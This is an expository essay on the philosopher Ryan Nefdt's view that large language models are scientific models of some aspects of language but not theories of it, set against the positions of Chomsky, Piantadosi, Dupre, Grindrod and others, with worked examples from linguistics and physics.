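# Ryan Nefdt on what large language models can show about human language

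## The dispute between Chomsky and Piantadosi, and where Nefdt stands

Ryan Nefdt is a philosopher of linguistics at the universities of Cape Town and Bristol. He holds that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are scientific models of some aspects of human language, but are not theories of language or models of the human mind's capacity for it. In *Are AI language models scientific models of language?* (2026), Ladyman and Nefdt argue that these models can capture the "modal structure" of a language, the pattern of what is possible, likely or ruled out in it, even if they work quite differently from a speaker's brain.

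Nefdt had laid the groundwork in 2023 by applying the philosopher Daniel Dennett's notion of a "real pattern" to language. A real pattern is a regularity that counts as real because it lets people compress and predict data. In *Counting (on) large language models*, Jones, Ladyman and Nefdt (2026) examine how to count these systems, because anyone who studies one scientifically should be able to identify it.

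Nefdt's view falls between two better-known ones. Noam Chomsky, whose work has shaped linguistics since the 1950s, said that large language models reveal nothing about human language. Steven Piantadosi, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, took the opposite view in a manuscript he posted in 2023, *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*.

### Word prediction and the grammar in the head

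A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a system of adjustable numerical weights, that engineers train on very large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or word fragment. A program first splits the text into tokens and turns each into a list of numbers. Given a sequence such as *the keys to the cabinet*, the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training then adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that did come next more probable. Formally, it seeks weights that minimize the sum of −log p(token | preceding tokens) over the whole text.

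Nobody tells the network what a subject or a verb is. But to make *are* more probable than *is* after *the keys to the cabinet*, its weights must somehow reflect that the verb agrees with *keys* and not with the nearer noun, *cabinet*. A mechanism called attention helps by letting distant words affect the prediction. Developers then usually adjust the network further using people's judgements of its answers. Ladyman and Nefdt point out that developers keep most of the details secret.

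Generative linguistics, the tradition that Chomsky founded, explains language by an internal system of rules for building sentence structures. For example, to turn *The accordion that is being repaired is out in the rain* into a question, English speakers move the second *is* to the front. The rule is to move the verb of the main clause, so it depends on the structure of the sentence rather than the order of its words. Generative linguists argue that children hear too little to determine rules like this, so part of the grammar must be inborn. This argument is called the "poverty of the stimulus", and the view it supports is called nativism.

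Chomsky also separates competence, a speaker's internal knowledge of a language, from performance, which is actual speaking, writing and understanding. Memory, attention, slips and aims shape performance. The grammar of English allows any number of *very*s before *tired*. Nobody will ever utter a million of them, but a linguist describing the grammar would be wrong to include a limit. On Chomsky's account, that linguist is describing an I-language, the system in an individual speaker's mind that generates expressions. A public language is one that a community shares, such as English or Swahili. Grindrod (2024), in *Modelling Language using Large Language Models*, argues that linguists should study this external, social object too, and that LLMs are good scientific models of it.

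An LLM's training text is entirely performance, and it comes from millions of speakers. Anyone who takes I-language to be the whole subject of linguistics will therefore be suspicious of LLMs from the start.

### Chomsky's dismissal

Chomsky was suspicious long before large language models existed. In 1969 he called the notion of the probability of a sentence "entirely useless". In a 2012 interview with Yarden Katz, he imagined someone abolishing the physics department and feeding endless video of the world outside the window into the biggest available computer. He said the computer would predict what happens next far better than physicists ever could, but would still not provide the kind of understanding that the sciences aim for.

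In November 2019, three years before ChatGPT, Chomsky applied the same standard to neural networks in the *Noam Chomsky* episode of the Artificial Intelligence podcast. He granted that deep learning is useful engineering, as a bulldozer is. He then said, in a passage quoted in the published version of Piantadosi's manuscript (2024): "Does it tell you anything about human language? Zero, nothing." In 2022 Chomsky told the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus that the only achievement of GPT-3, then OpenAI's best-known language model, was to use up a lot of California's energy. He also compared such models to a physicist whose theory consists of the words "Anything goes", which would accommodate every law of nature but also everything impossible.

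The best-known statement of the case came in March 2023, when Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull published an essay in the *New York Times*, "The False Promise of ChatGPT". They granted that the models were useful in some narrow domains, but argued that "ineradicable defects" set them far apart from human reasoning and language. This is the weaker version of the case because it depends partly on what the models get wrong. As Piantadosi notes, readers quickly pointed out that the models of the day already handled several of the essay's examples, including *John is too stubborn to talk to*.

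The 2012 version does not have this problem because it concedes predictive success in advance, so fluent text cannot count against it. It rests on the idea that a system can reproduce a behaviour without explaining the faculty that produces it in people. Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023), three linguists on Chomsky's side of the dispute, give two examples in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* to show that matching output does not reveal the mechanism behind it. Two clocks can look identical and keep the same time although one is digital and the other analogue. Similarly, the fact that jets fly does not show that birds burn jet fuel.

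That is a serious argument, and it would be a complete defence if generative linguists had only argued this way, but they have also made claims about what a learner can do, which engineers can test by building one. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, recall an example from a 2015 review article that Chomsky co-wrote. English speakers accept *How many cars did they ask if the mechanics fixed?* but reject the version that asks how many mechanics fixed the cars. Chomsky and his co-authors said that statistical methods could not separate the two questions without built-in formal structure.

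### Piantadosi's case

Piantadosi starts from the fact that somebody has now built one. His boldest claim is that LLMs are "bona fide linguistic theories", an idea he takes from the linguist Marco Baroni. He explains it by analogy. Suppose a physicist does not know whether gravity weakens with distance or with the square of distance. She can write one equation that covers both possibilities:

F(r, α) = α · 1/r + (1 − α) · 1/r²

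She then measures some forces and looks for the α that makes her data most probable. A value near 1 favours the first law and a value near 0 the second, so fitting the parameter is the same as comparing the theories. He says the weights of a neural network do this on a much larger scale. They span a space of possible accounts of language, and training searches that space for the account that best predicts the text. The trained weights contain that account, but in a form that takes further scientific work to read.

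Piantadosi describes the model's computations as graded, so that many influences each push a prediction a little, whereas a generative grammar has rules that either apply or don't. He thinks nothing is lost by this, since a graded system can still settle on an all-or-nothing pattern, as α can settle at 0. On his account, the network also stores vast numbers of constructions (particular patterns of words with their meanings) and represents grammar and meaning together. Chomsky had used *Colorless green ideas sleep furiously* to show that grammar is independent of meaning. Piantadosi asked ChatGPT for ten more sentences like it and got *Purple fluffy clouds dream wildly* and nine others of much the same form. Most of them make more sense than Chomsky's, which Piantadosi admits is a weakness. He still takes the list as evidence that a system can mix grammar with meaning and generalise over grammar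 when the task calls for it.

Generative linguists had proposed that some principles of grammar are innate, such as those governing which noun a word like *herself* can refer to and the positions from which a question word can move. Engineers built none of these principles into LLMs, yet the models produce grammatical text. Piantadosi wrote in the abstract of his 2023 manuscript that this undermines "virtually every strong claim" for innateness that generative linguists have made. In the abstract of the 2024 chapter, he wrote a little more mildly that it undermines strong claims. But he still writes in the chapter itself that LLMs "essentially lay this issue to rest", which is not quite consistent with his statement a few lines later that it will be important to see how they do on human-sized amounts of text.

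Piantadosi has a good answer to the charge that "anything goes". Many kinds of network can in principle approximate any pattern, but they differ greatly in how well they learn to predict text, and those differences are evidence about which design principles matter. He adds that generative linguists have avoided contests of this kind. A variant of the early model GPT-2 scored nearly 90% on SyntaxGym, a public set of tests covering many of the constructions that syntacticians study, but apparently nobody had entered a Chomskyan grammar.

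*Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) calls this position "eliminativism", the view that LLMs can replace traditional theories. The label fits what he says about Chomsky's rules and methods, but it fits his closing pages less well. There he keeps the hierarchical structure of sentences, the puzzles that generative linguists discovered, and the search for the mental computations behind language.

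### Are language models theories?

Kodner and colleagues reject the gravity analogy. The physicist in it already has two hypotheses, both taken from classical mechanics and short enough to write on one line. The fitting procedure chooses between them but doesn't produce them. With an LLM, nobody wrote down the candidate hypotheses or can read off which one was chosen. Kodner and colleagues instead compare LLMs to neural networks that predict the motion of three bodies attracting one another, for which physics has no general formula. These networks have become good at predicting the motion, but it would be absurd to conclude that they should replace mechanics.

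Their other main objection is that the tests depend on linguistics. We can find out whether a model has learned the grammar of *herself* only if we already know what that grammar is, and linguists supplied that knowledge. Poorly designed tests can also overstate what a model has learned. Kodner and colleagues inspected BLiMP, a widely used collection of paired good and bad sentences on various points of grammar. Its sentences on subject-verb agreement are meant to test whether a model can handle agreement at a distance, but in two thirds of them the subject is right next to the verb. In the rest, the verb must always agree with the first noun. A model could therefore score 100% with the rule "agree with the leftmost noun", which has nothing to do with sentence structure.

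In another 2023 reply, the linguist Roni Katzir argued that a model of a human learner should, at minimum, draw the distinctions that humans draw after exposure to a similar amount of language. English speakers accept *the person that Mary met and that John talked about* but reject *the person that Mary met and that John talked about his idea*, because a gap in one half requires a gap in the other. Given a longer pair of this type, ChatGPT chose the bad sentence. Katzir also argued that LLMs do not distinguish what is likely from what is grammatical, and that they have no counterpart to the difference between competence and performance. People who misunderstand a complicated sentence often get it right on a second reading, but GPT-3.5 gave the same wrong answer when told to think longer.

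Some of this is now out of date. Katzir had to use GPT-3.5 for the tangled sentence because GPT-4 could already parse such sentences, and later models that reason at length before answering often do better with extra time. The minimum condition is much less dated, because it concerns what a model learns from the amount of language a child is exposed to, and a bigger model trained on more text does not meet it.

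Piantadosi answered his critics in a postscript written in the summer of 2023. He says single sentences cannot decide between theories until the critics specify which phenomena matter and show how an implemented version of Chomsky's grammar does on the same sentences. That is a fair rule for comparing two theories, but Katzir was asking whether one of them meets a minimum standard, which does not depend on how its rival scores. Katzir had also listed patterns that hold across the known languages and that LLMs give no reason to expect. The postscript responds better to this point, since Piantadosi cites explanations for several of these patterns that are based on memory or general cognition and need no inborn grammar.

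Piantadosi partly concedes the central charge, agreeing that nobody currently knows how the models do what they do. He says he argued that they do it somehow, that their way is almost certainly different from Chomsky's, and that it works very well. He denies that a theory must be intuitively comprehensible, citing quantum mechanics. But physicists can write quantum mechanics down in a few equations and use them to predict the results of experiments nobody has run. Kodner and colleagues object that LLMs provide no statement of that kind, an objection that has little to do with intuition.

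The claim that the models' way is "almost certainly different" also needs more support than he gives it. Engineers did not build Chomsky's principles into the models, but something like them could still form during training. Piantadosi accepts that a network that handles *herself* correctly may contain computations similar to the principles linguists proposed, though he thinks these are very unlikely to take the form generative syntax predicts. The success of LLMs is therefore stronger evidence against the claim that the principles must be inborn than against the claim that they describe English.

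### Where the parties divide

Like Nefdt, Futrell and Mahowald reject both extremes. They treat grammatical structure as a real pattern in Dennett's sense, which both linguists and LLMs can detect. In a commentary published with their article, Nefdt and Ladyman welcome the idea and ask whether these patterns are in what people say and write or in their minds.

The parties first disagree about what LLMs are models of. Chomsky thinks they imitate some regularities in data. Piantadosi thinks they are theories of language and promising hypotheses about how the mind handles it. Ladyman and Nefdt place them between a mere model of a body of text and a full model of human cognition. Both sides of the debate cite Ptolemy, whose model of the heavens put the Earth at the centre and still predicted the movements of the planets well. Kodner and colleagues use his model as a warning that prediction is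 not explanation, while Ladyman and Nefdt use it as an example of a model that got something right about the heavens despite being wrong about their arrangement.

The parties also disagree about whether a system trained on performance can reveal anything about competence. Piantadosi considers it a strength of the models that engineers ignored the distinction. The philosopher Gabe Dupre has argued that competence and performance differ in kind, so competence can't be derived from performance, however much the performance is cleaned up. Ladyman and Nefdt reply that it must be possible to recover something of competence from performance, though they accept that LLMs probably produce their output differently from people.

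On innateness, Piantadosi thinks the argument from the poverty of the stimulus is finished. His opponents point out that LLMs train on thousands of times more language than a child hears, and some add that the models learn "impossible" languages no child could acquire. Ladyman and Nefdt say only that LLMs give grounds for questioning strong claims of innateness and are "decent" models of language learning under idealised conditions.

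## Nefdt's case that language models are scientific models but not theories

Nefdt came to language models from an older question about what kind of thing a language is. Chomsky locates it in the individual mind, Platonists think it is an abstract object like a set, and sociolinguists look to the norms that people develop in a society. In his inaugural lecture at Cape Town, which UCT News reported in *Patterns of language* (2026), Nefdt answered that languages are "complex, biologically real patterns", a bit like murmurations of birds, ant colonies and economies.

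### Grammars as compression

He had developed the idea in his 2023 book *Language, Science, and Structure* and given a short version in *Real patterns and the structure of language* (2023). Both rely on Dennett's idea of compression, by which a series contains a pattern if it can be conveyed in a message shorter than a full list of its items, and is random otherwise.

For Nefdt, a grammar is a shorter message of this kind. One of his examples is the rule that an English sentence consists of a noun phrase and a verb phrase. Suppose a small fragment of English has 100 noun phrases and 100 verb phrases, and any noun phrase can combine with any verb phrase to make a sentence. A full list would contain 10,000 sentences, while a grammar needs only the 200 phrases and one rule. In the book, Nefdt calls languages "non-redundant real patterns" (quoted in Kertész, 2025, *Ryan M. Nefdt*). "Non-redundant"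 means that science would lose predictions or explanations without them.

Nefdt also holds that discrete rules, which either apply or don't, are a special case of continuous processes. To see how this could be so, suppose every string of words gets a score from 0 to 1. A statistical model may use any score, while a traditional grammar uses only 0 for bad strings and 1 for good ones. Linguists who think in rules therefore don't need to reject probabilities. But this mathematical point doesn't settle whether a speaker's brain uses discrete rules or the more general continuous processes.

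Many things besides language contain regularities, including birdsong and chess games. Stanton argued in 2025 that Nefdt's analysis fails to separate language from non-language. Nefdt replied in *Patterns and Linguistic Reality* (2026) by stressing that the linguistic community helps determine which patterns are real. This reply is sensible, but it means that the community, rather than compression, distinguishes language from everything else.

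### Model organisms

None of this implies that an LLM is a scientific model, and in 2025 Nefdt still thought it unclear whether one is. In favour of the idea, he noted that LLMs learn rare constructions such as *happy as we were* from few examples. Some neuroscientists also think that brains, like neural networks, work by fitting huge numbers of parameters to dense data. Against the idea, he noted that LLMs train on far more text than a child hears and split words into tokens where no linguist would.

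He also cited a 2019 experiment by Chaabouni and colleagues. The most frequent words in human languages tend to be the shortest, but the neural networks in the experiment showed the opposite pattern until the researchers added a penalty for long messages. This is weaker evidence than it looks because those networks were inventing their own code, whereas an LLM trained on English gets its word lengths from English speakers.

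At that point, Nefdt preferred to describe LLMs as "model organisms". Biologists study mice to learn about people, but linguists have had no equivalent because no animal has anything close to human language. LLMs might fill that role, since researchers can probe them and compare architectures. One objection is that LLMs, unlike mice, don't share an evolutionary history with us. Nefdt replied that breeders often change laboratory animals until they differ considerably from wild ones.

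Philip Resnik, a linguist at the University of Maryland, strengthens the objection in a commentary on Futrell and Mahowald's article. Researchers choose mice to study tumours and ferrets to study influenza because they already know that mice share cancer pathways with people and that ferrets share features of our lungs. Nobody yet has comparable knowledge of what LLMs share with speakers.

### Nine theses about models

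In January 2026 Ladyman and Nefdt made a stronger claim, namely that they "establish that LLMs are scientific models". They begin with scientific models in general and list nine theses about them, which fall into four groups:

- Science needs models as well as theories to represent actual systems accurately. Different models suit different purposes, so one system can have several.
- Models are approximate and idealised. They leave things out, they need not match their target part for part, and they can contain "surplus structure" that represents nothing.
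- A model can represent phenomena without representing the causes or mechanisms behind them.
- A model can represent modal structure.

Their example is the Newtonian model of Mercury's orbit. It treats the planet and the Sun as points, ignores Mercury's magnetic field, gives no mechanism for how gravity travels, and gets the orbit slightly wrong. It is still a scientific model, so differences from brains and mistakes don't by themselves disqualify LLMs as models of language.

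Resnik has a stricter standard. He says the parts of a model must correspond in a structured way to parts of the real system, and he concludes that LLMs are useful tools but not models of human language processing. The second group of theses doesn't fully answer him, because a model that doesn't have to match its target completely may still have to match it partly.

### From Ptolemy to Newton

Ladyman and Nefdt use "modal structure" as a broad term for causes, mechanisms, laws and probabilities. A model captures some of it if its regularities are "projectible", meaning they keep giving correct predictions in new cases. Astronomy shows that this comes in degrees.

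| Model | What it captures | What it omits or gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A record of observed positions | Regularities that carry over to future positions | Any arrangement of the planets |
| Ptolemy | Positions, to several significant figures | Puts the Earth at the centre; its circles within circles need not be real motions |
| Kepler | The planets' motions around the Sun | The forces that produce the motions |
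| Newton | The force of gravity, and the small departures from Kepler's ellipses that it causes | How gravity travels; part of Mercury's motion |

The later models also answer more what-if questions. Kepler found that the square of a planet's period T is proportional to the cube of its average distance a from the Sun:

T² = k · a³

Kepler could only work out k from observations, but Newton's theory explains its value. If we ignore the planet's own small mass, k = 4π²/(G · M), where G is the gravitational constant and M is the mass of the Sun. Newton's theory therefore predicts, as Kepler's model cannot, that if the Sun were twice as heavy, a planet at the same distance would complete its orbit in about 71% of the time it takes now.

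Ladyman and Nefdt suggest that LLMs lie "somewhere between Ptolemy's and Kepler's models". That is generous if LLMs are judged on predictive success alone. Kepler's model was built to fit the positions of the planets, but it also implies that Venus and Mercury show a full set of phases, like the Moon. In Ptolemy's usual arrangement, Venus always stays between the Earth and the Sun, so it can never look full. Predicting the next token, however well, is closer to Ptolemy's success, because it only fits the kind of data the model was built to fit.

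Ladyman and Nefdt also have to explain how anything could be a model of language when scholars disagree about what language is. They appeal to the history of the thermometer, as told by the philosopher Hasok Chang. People measured temperature reliably and precisely decades before they had a successful theory of what they were measuring. LLMs might likewise be measuring language before anyone has a successful theory of it.

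The history shows that measurement can come before theory, but not what an LLM measures, if anything. Early thermometers that were open to the air also responded to atmospheric pressure, and scientists had to learn to separate its effect from that of temperature. An LLM's probabilities depend on even more factors. Futrell and Mahowald report that GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical string *Snails died the old* a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ and the grammatical *The ancient crustaceans expired* about 2⁻⁵⁵. The ungrammatical string is about 64 times more probable because its words are more common. To isolate grammar, researchers compare sentences that differ only in the grammatical point at issue, but they already need some theory of grammar to construct those sentences.

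### Models of text or models of language

Some critics say that LLMs are models only of their training text. In 2022 Veres proposed renaming them "corpus models", because they learn only from data and pick up its biases. That year the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij wrote that such a model can be "a convenient summary of data" but fails to explain why the data has the pattern it does.

Ladyman and Nefdt agree that LLMs are good models of their training text because they predict it so well. That text is a sample of everything people write and say. To the extent that an LLM also predicts text from outside the sample, it is a model of that wider usage, even if it inherits the sample's biases. Cosmologists likewise learn about the universe by fitting statistical models to telescope data. Ladyman and Nefdt add that a body of text must have modal structure, or nobody could predict it, and that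 this structure can't be completely independent of the structure of the language.

This reply to Veres is convincing as far as it goes, but another helps their case less. They point out that LLMs don't learn from text alone, because developers also fine-tune them with human feedback. But that feedback rewards helpful, honest and harmless answers, so it may well make a model's writing less like ordinary human writing. Grindrod avoids this problem by considering an idealised LLM without the commercial tuning.

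A harsher version of the objection comes from generative linguistics. *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025), another commentary on Futrell and Mahowald, calls LLMs "useless for linguistics" because they analyse strings of words. Futrell and Mahowald respond in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) that a system trained on strings may represent more than strings. People learn language from sound, and nobody concludes that they can represent only sounds.

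None of these replies answers van Rooij's complaint. Ladyman and Nefdt are right that a model can represent a pattern without explaining it, but in saying so they concede her point that a summary of data, even a very good one, may leave the pattern unexplained.

### Why not theories?

In a footnote, Ladyman and Nefdt set aside the question of whether LLMs are theories, though they tend to side with the linguist Christopher Potts, who thinks that LLMs can contribute to linguistic theory but fall short of full theoretical status. They say little else about the question, so the arguments for this view have to come from elsewhere.

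Marco Baroni, from whom Piantadosi took the idea that LLMs are theories, states it most precisely. He treats the untrained network as the general theory and the network trained on a particular language as a grammar of that language, because the trained network can predict which sentences an idealised speaker would accept. Grindrod replies that a theory must explain as well as predict. Following the philosopher Michael Weisberg, he distinguishes between describing a phenomenon directly and building a stand-in and studying that instead. He considers an LLM a stand-in, which leaves "the job of theory-construction still to be done".

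The psychologists Ambridge and Blything argued in 2024 that LLMs are better than linguists' theories at predicting which verbs people accept in which constructions. According to *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics*, views of this kind liken language to financial markets and insect colonies, whose behaviour comes from vast numbers of interactions rather than simple principles. On these views, a true theory of language might be too complicated to grasp intuitively. Nefdt used almost the same comparisons in his lecture but concluded that languages emerge from simple rule-based systems of coordination. If he is right, there is a short theory of language to look for, and LLMs are not that theory.

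Treating a commercial product as a theory is also impractical because its maker can withdraw it, whereas scientists can go on testing a published theory whether or not its inventor still supports it. Mark Dingemanse and Christine Cuskley give an example in their commentary on Futrell and Mahowald. OpenAI withdrew the model text-davinci-002 in late 2023, and Ambridge and Blything had to report that the available replacement was worse at complex tasks.

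Collins (2024), in *The simple reason LLMs are not scientific models*, gives a mathematical argument. Neural networks are universal function approximators, which means that they can match any function by adding up enough generic ones. The best-known method of this kind is the Fourier series:

f(x) ≈ a₀ + a₁ cos x + b₁ sin x + a₂ cos 2x + b₂ sin 2x + …

With enough terms, this sum will fit practically any repeating curve, so Collins concludes that the representations in such a system are arbitrary. The same criticism applies to Ptolemy's circles within circles. But a method that can fit anything may still produce meaningful parts. Tide tables, for example, also come from sums of cosines, and the largest terms match the cycles of the Moon and the Sun. Researchers have to examine the parts of an LLM to find out whether they correspond to anything in language. Despite his title, Collins's stated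 conclusion is that LLMs are not theories, which Ladyman and Nefdt can accept.

### The nearest allies

Grindrod is more definite than Nefdt about what LLMs model. He takes them to model a public language, which he understands as a set of conventions. Conventions belong to groups and show up in usage, so a huge record of many people's usage is the right kind of evidence for them. His proposal is clearer because more samples of a community's usage can show that the model is wrong.

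Grindrod also wants more from the model's internal workings. The same equations that described predators and prey in the Adriatic were later used by an economist to model employment and wages, so what a model represents depends on how scientists interpret it. That interpretation includes a standard of accuracy. "Dynamical" fidelity requires the model's output to resemble the real output, while "representational" fidelity requires the model to produce it in a similar way. Nefdt wrote in 2023 that neural networks have remarkable dynamical fidelity but lack representational fidelity. Grindrod thinks dynamical fidelity alone is not enough, and hopes to match features inside LLMs with particular conventions. Nefdt has since moved somewhat closer to Grindrod's view, as he and Ladyman now count experiments on a network's internal activity as evidence.

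Futrell and Mahowald, who also start from Dennett, regard grammatical notions such as "subject" as high-level descriptions of a messy reality in brains and networks. In their commentary, Nefdt and Ladyman suggest this may be the wrong way round. Dennett's own example was the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules. A live cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are alive. Moving shapes called gliders emerge from these rules. If language is like that, the formal rules of grammar correspond to the rules of the game, and the patterns in language emerge from them.

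Futrell and Mahowald answer that beliefs are a better comparison. People believe that the moon is not made of cheese without ever having thought about it, so probably nothing in the head consistently corresponds to that belief. We can still predict what people do by attributing beliefs to them. Futrell and Mahowald have the stronger argument, and Nefdt's earlier work supports it. He argued in 2023 that a grammar is a compressed description of a language, which would make it a high-level summary rather than the underlying physics.

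*Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* uses the word "modal" differently from Ladyman and Nefdt, who mean that an LLM represents what is possible or likely in a language. This later paper treats LLMs as "minimal models", which need not resemble their target, and uses them to test claims about what is necessary. Its example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which he placed two kinds of counters on a grid and moved any counter that had too few neighbours of its own kind. Segregation can arise even when counters are moved only if fewer than about a third of their neighbours are of their own kind. This result undermines the belief that segregation requires strong prejudice, though it doesn't explain segregation in any actual city.

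An LLM could similarly provide a "how-possibly" explanation by showing that a system can acquire some piece of grammar without a supposedly necessary inborn constraint. A "how-actually" explanation would have to identify the mechanism that people use, and the paper argues that current LLMs don't provide one. Even a how-possibly explanation requires a scenario that informed judges find credible. This proposal is more modest than Ladyman and Nefdt's, since it doesn't require an LLM to resemble a language, but it is easier to test.

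### Is the claim too cheap?

A table of how often each English word follows every other word predicts new text better than chance, so by Ladyman and Nefdt's definition it captures some modal structure of English. They accept this consequence, since they say the same of a bare record of planetary positions. But then almost any model that predicts anything captures modal structure, so saying that LLMs do tells us very little about them.

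Dennett's tests for a real pattern don't remove the difficulty. As McAllister reports them, they are projectability and economy of description. Economy has a standard measure, the length in bits of the model plus whatever someone would need to recover the text from it:

total length = size of model + sum of −log₂ p(token | preceding tokens)

Training an LLM reduces the second term, so it is a search for compression, although the training formula doesn't limit the model's size. Llama 2's 70 billion parameters take up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, while its 2 trillion training tokens come to roughly 8 terabytes of text at four bytes each. The LLM is therefore far smaller than its training text, but the word table can pass the same tests. Raphaël Millière, a philosopher at Oxford, makes a related point in his commentary on Futrell and Mahowald, calling "real pattern" an "intentionally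 liberal notion" that many statistical regularities will satisfy.

An LLM captures much more than the word table does. After *the keys to the cabinet*, the table uses only *cabinet*, which gives no reason to predict *are*. A table of longer sequences would need at least five words to connect *keys* with the verb, and it too would fail if a few more words came between them. LLMs usually get such cases right.

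Millière proposes a stricter test. Researchers run a network on a sentence with a plural subject and on one with a singular subject, then copy part of its internal activity from the singular run into the plural run. If the predicted verb changes from *are* to *is*, and does so across many new sentences, they have evidence that this part of the network represents the subject's number. Millière adds that they must limit how freely they match parts of the network to parts of a grammar, because with enough freedom any network would count as following any procedure. Researchers can use such a result to answer a what-if question about the sentence, but the word table has no internal part they could use this way. Without such results, calling an LLM a model of the modal structure of English means little more than that it predicts English text.

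## Whether language models bear on competence

An LLM could capture the patterns of English very well and still have no bearing on competence, the knowledge of English in a speaker's head. Dupre (2021) gives the most detailed argument for this view in *(What) Can Deep Learning Contribute to Theoretical Linguistics?*. He assumes that linguistics is a branch of psychology, so a true theory of English describes the system that English speakers actually have.

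### Dupre's argument

Dupre distinguishes a function that generates all the strings of words speakers find acceptable from one that builds the mental structures speakers then interpret or pronounce. At best, training on text will find a function of the first kind. Engineers don't mind which one, as long as it produces the right strings, but linguists want the particular function that people use.

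In algebra, for example, the formulas (x + 1)² and x² + 2x + 1 give the same value for every x but describe different calculations, so nobody could tell from the answers alone which one produced them. Engineers also can't train a network directly on the mental function, because nobody can observe the structures that are its inputs and outputs.

Dupre argues that performance differs from competence systematically as well as through random noise, such as when people say *um* or lose their thread. A network trained on enough text could average out the noise, but more text doesn't remove a systematic difference.

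Speakers may learn some sentence patterns as conventions that their grammar doesn't generate. The echo question *Alejandro said what?* leaves *what* at the end, although English questions normally put it at the front. *Saw Marcel at the shops earlier* drops the subject that English normally requires. Dupre thinks linguists often do better to treat such sentences as learned exceptions. A network would learn them along with everything else, and nothing in its training text marks them as exceptions.

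Sentences can also have structure that speakers don't pronounce. In *The team that the millionaire bought lost*, *the team* is both the subject of *lost* and the object of *bought*. According to mainstream generative theory, the mental structure contains the phrase twice, roughly *the team [that the millionaire bought the team] lost*, and speakers pronounce only the first copy. Linguists support such claims with evidence from other languages, children's errors and the brain. The silent copy never appears in text, so the simplest system for producing the text may well do without it.

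Dupre sees no particular reason to expect a network to arrive at the human system, though he doesn't rule it out. To the extent that mainstream generative linguistics is right, and competence may bear little resemblance to performance, he concludes that language models are unlikely to shed light on competence.

His examples depend heavily on that condition. Dupre admits that a more complicated grammar could generate echo questions, if linguists accepted one. Echo questions are therefore evidence of a gap only for someone who already prefers the simpler grammar.

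### Ladyman and Nefdt's replies

Ladyman and Nefdt first question the condition. Many linguists reject Dupre's account of their field, including construction grammarians, who describe a language as a stock of learned patterns that pair forms with meanings. For them an echo question is another such pattern. Dupre answers that even these linguists separate knowledge of a language from slips and memory limits. They do, but his conclusion depends on a wide gap between competence and performance, and these linguists accept only a narrow one. Ladyman and Nefdt's objection therefore limits his argument to generative linguistics, where it may still hold.

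They next reply that we must be able to learn something about competence from performance, because otherwise most of computational linguistics would be irrelevant to the study of language. This argument is weak as it stands, since a committed generative linguist could accept that most of computational linguistics is engineering. A better reason is that linguists themselves rely on performance. When they ask speakers whether a sentence sounds acceptable, the answers are behaviour, and Dupre agrees that behaviour is evidence about competence. The disagreement is over whether next-word prediction is a good way to extract that evidence.

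Ladyman and Nefdt concede that predicting the next word over massive amounts of text is unlikely to reveal the mechanisms behind human language, even if it identifies some patterns. Their final reply is their general point that a model can capture modal structure without capturing the mechanism.

However, Dupre says that linguistics describes the speaker's system by its rules and structures, at a more abstract level than the brain's mechanisms, which he explicitly leaves to neuroscience and psycholinguistics. An LLM could differ from the brain in every mechanism and still contain the same rules, or it could produce the same sentences using different rules. In their last reply, Ladyman and Nefdt don't say which is the case.

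Ladyman and Nefdt's concession is compatible with part of Chomsky's position, since they agree that LLMs provide only indirect access to the subject of linguistics if that subject is I-language. But Chomsky's claim that LLMs reveal nothing about human language is too strong even for Dupre, who thinks that once linguists have described competence, networks could help test how much of it a child could learn from experience.

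### Agreement and missing words

Ladyman and Nefdt also cite experiments, most of them on networks that are now old and small. In 2016 Linzen and colleagues tested LSTMs on subject-verb agreement in sentences from Wikipedia. An LSTM is an older type of network that reads one word at a time and keeps a running memory. Some sentences had "attractors", nouns between the subject and the verb that differ from the subject in number, like *cabinet* in *the keys to the cabinet*. Ladyman and Nefdt report that the network was right 99% of the time, and 82% of the time even with four attractors.

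Those figures come from networks that the researchers trained specifically to predict the number of the verb. As Millière (2024) explains in *Language Models as Models of Language*, the network trained only to predict the next word had an error rate of 6.78%, and with four attractors it did much worse than the 50% accuracy expected from guessing. A network that matched the verb to the nearest noun would get such sentences wrong every time, which suggests that this network was doing something similar.

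Later work supports Ladyman and Nefdt better than the study they describe does. In 2018 Gulordava and colleagues replaced the content words in their test sentences with random ones, which left the sentences grammatical but meaningless, and the accuracy of their next-word networks fell only slightly. In 2019 Goldberg tested BERT, which fills in missing words and is a small Transformer, the type of network behind today's LLMs. BERT was nearly perfect on the agreement test, even with several attractors.

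Other experiments use surprisal, which measures how improbable a word is in its context:

surprisal = −log₂ p(word | preceding words)

A word with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with probability 1/1024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. Wilcox and colleagues used this measure in 2018 to study filler-gap dependencies. In *I know what the dog devoured at noon*, *what* is the filler, and the gap is the empty place after *devoured* where its object would normally go. A filler needs a gap, and a gap needs a filler. The probabilities in this example are invented:

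| Sentence | Word measured | Probability | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| I know that the dog devoured the pie at noon | the (after *devoured*) | 1/4 | 2 bits |
| *Ungrammatical:* I know what the dog devoured the pie at noon | the (after *devoured*) | 1/32 | 5 bits |
| *Ungrammatical:* I know that the dog devoured at noon | at | 1/1024 | 10 bits |
| I know what the dog devoured at noon | at | 1/64 | 6 bits |

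Changing *that* to *what* makes an object 3 bits more surprising and a missing object 4 bits less surprising. The total effect is (5 − 2) + (10 − 6) = 7 bits. A network insensitive to the connection between fillers and gaps would score about zero.

Wilcox and colleagues found that LSTMs were sensitive to the connection. The networks also respected some "island" constraints, which rule out gaps in certain positions, such as after *bought* in *What did you make the claim that Kyle bought?* Researchers dispute whether this sensitivity was grammatical, and a later study found that such networks missed some island constraints.

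Ladyman and Nefdt present the surprisal results as evidence that networks can handle the hidden structure Dupre describes. The results show that networks can keep track of a missing object, but not that they represent a silent second copy of *what*. Some theories of grammar describe the same sentences without silent copies, and the results fit those theories just as well.

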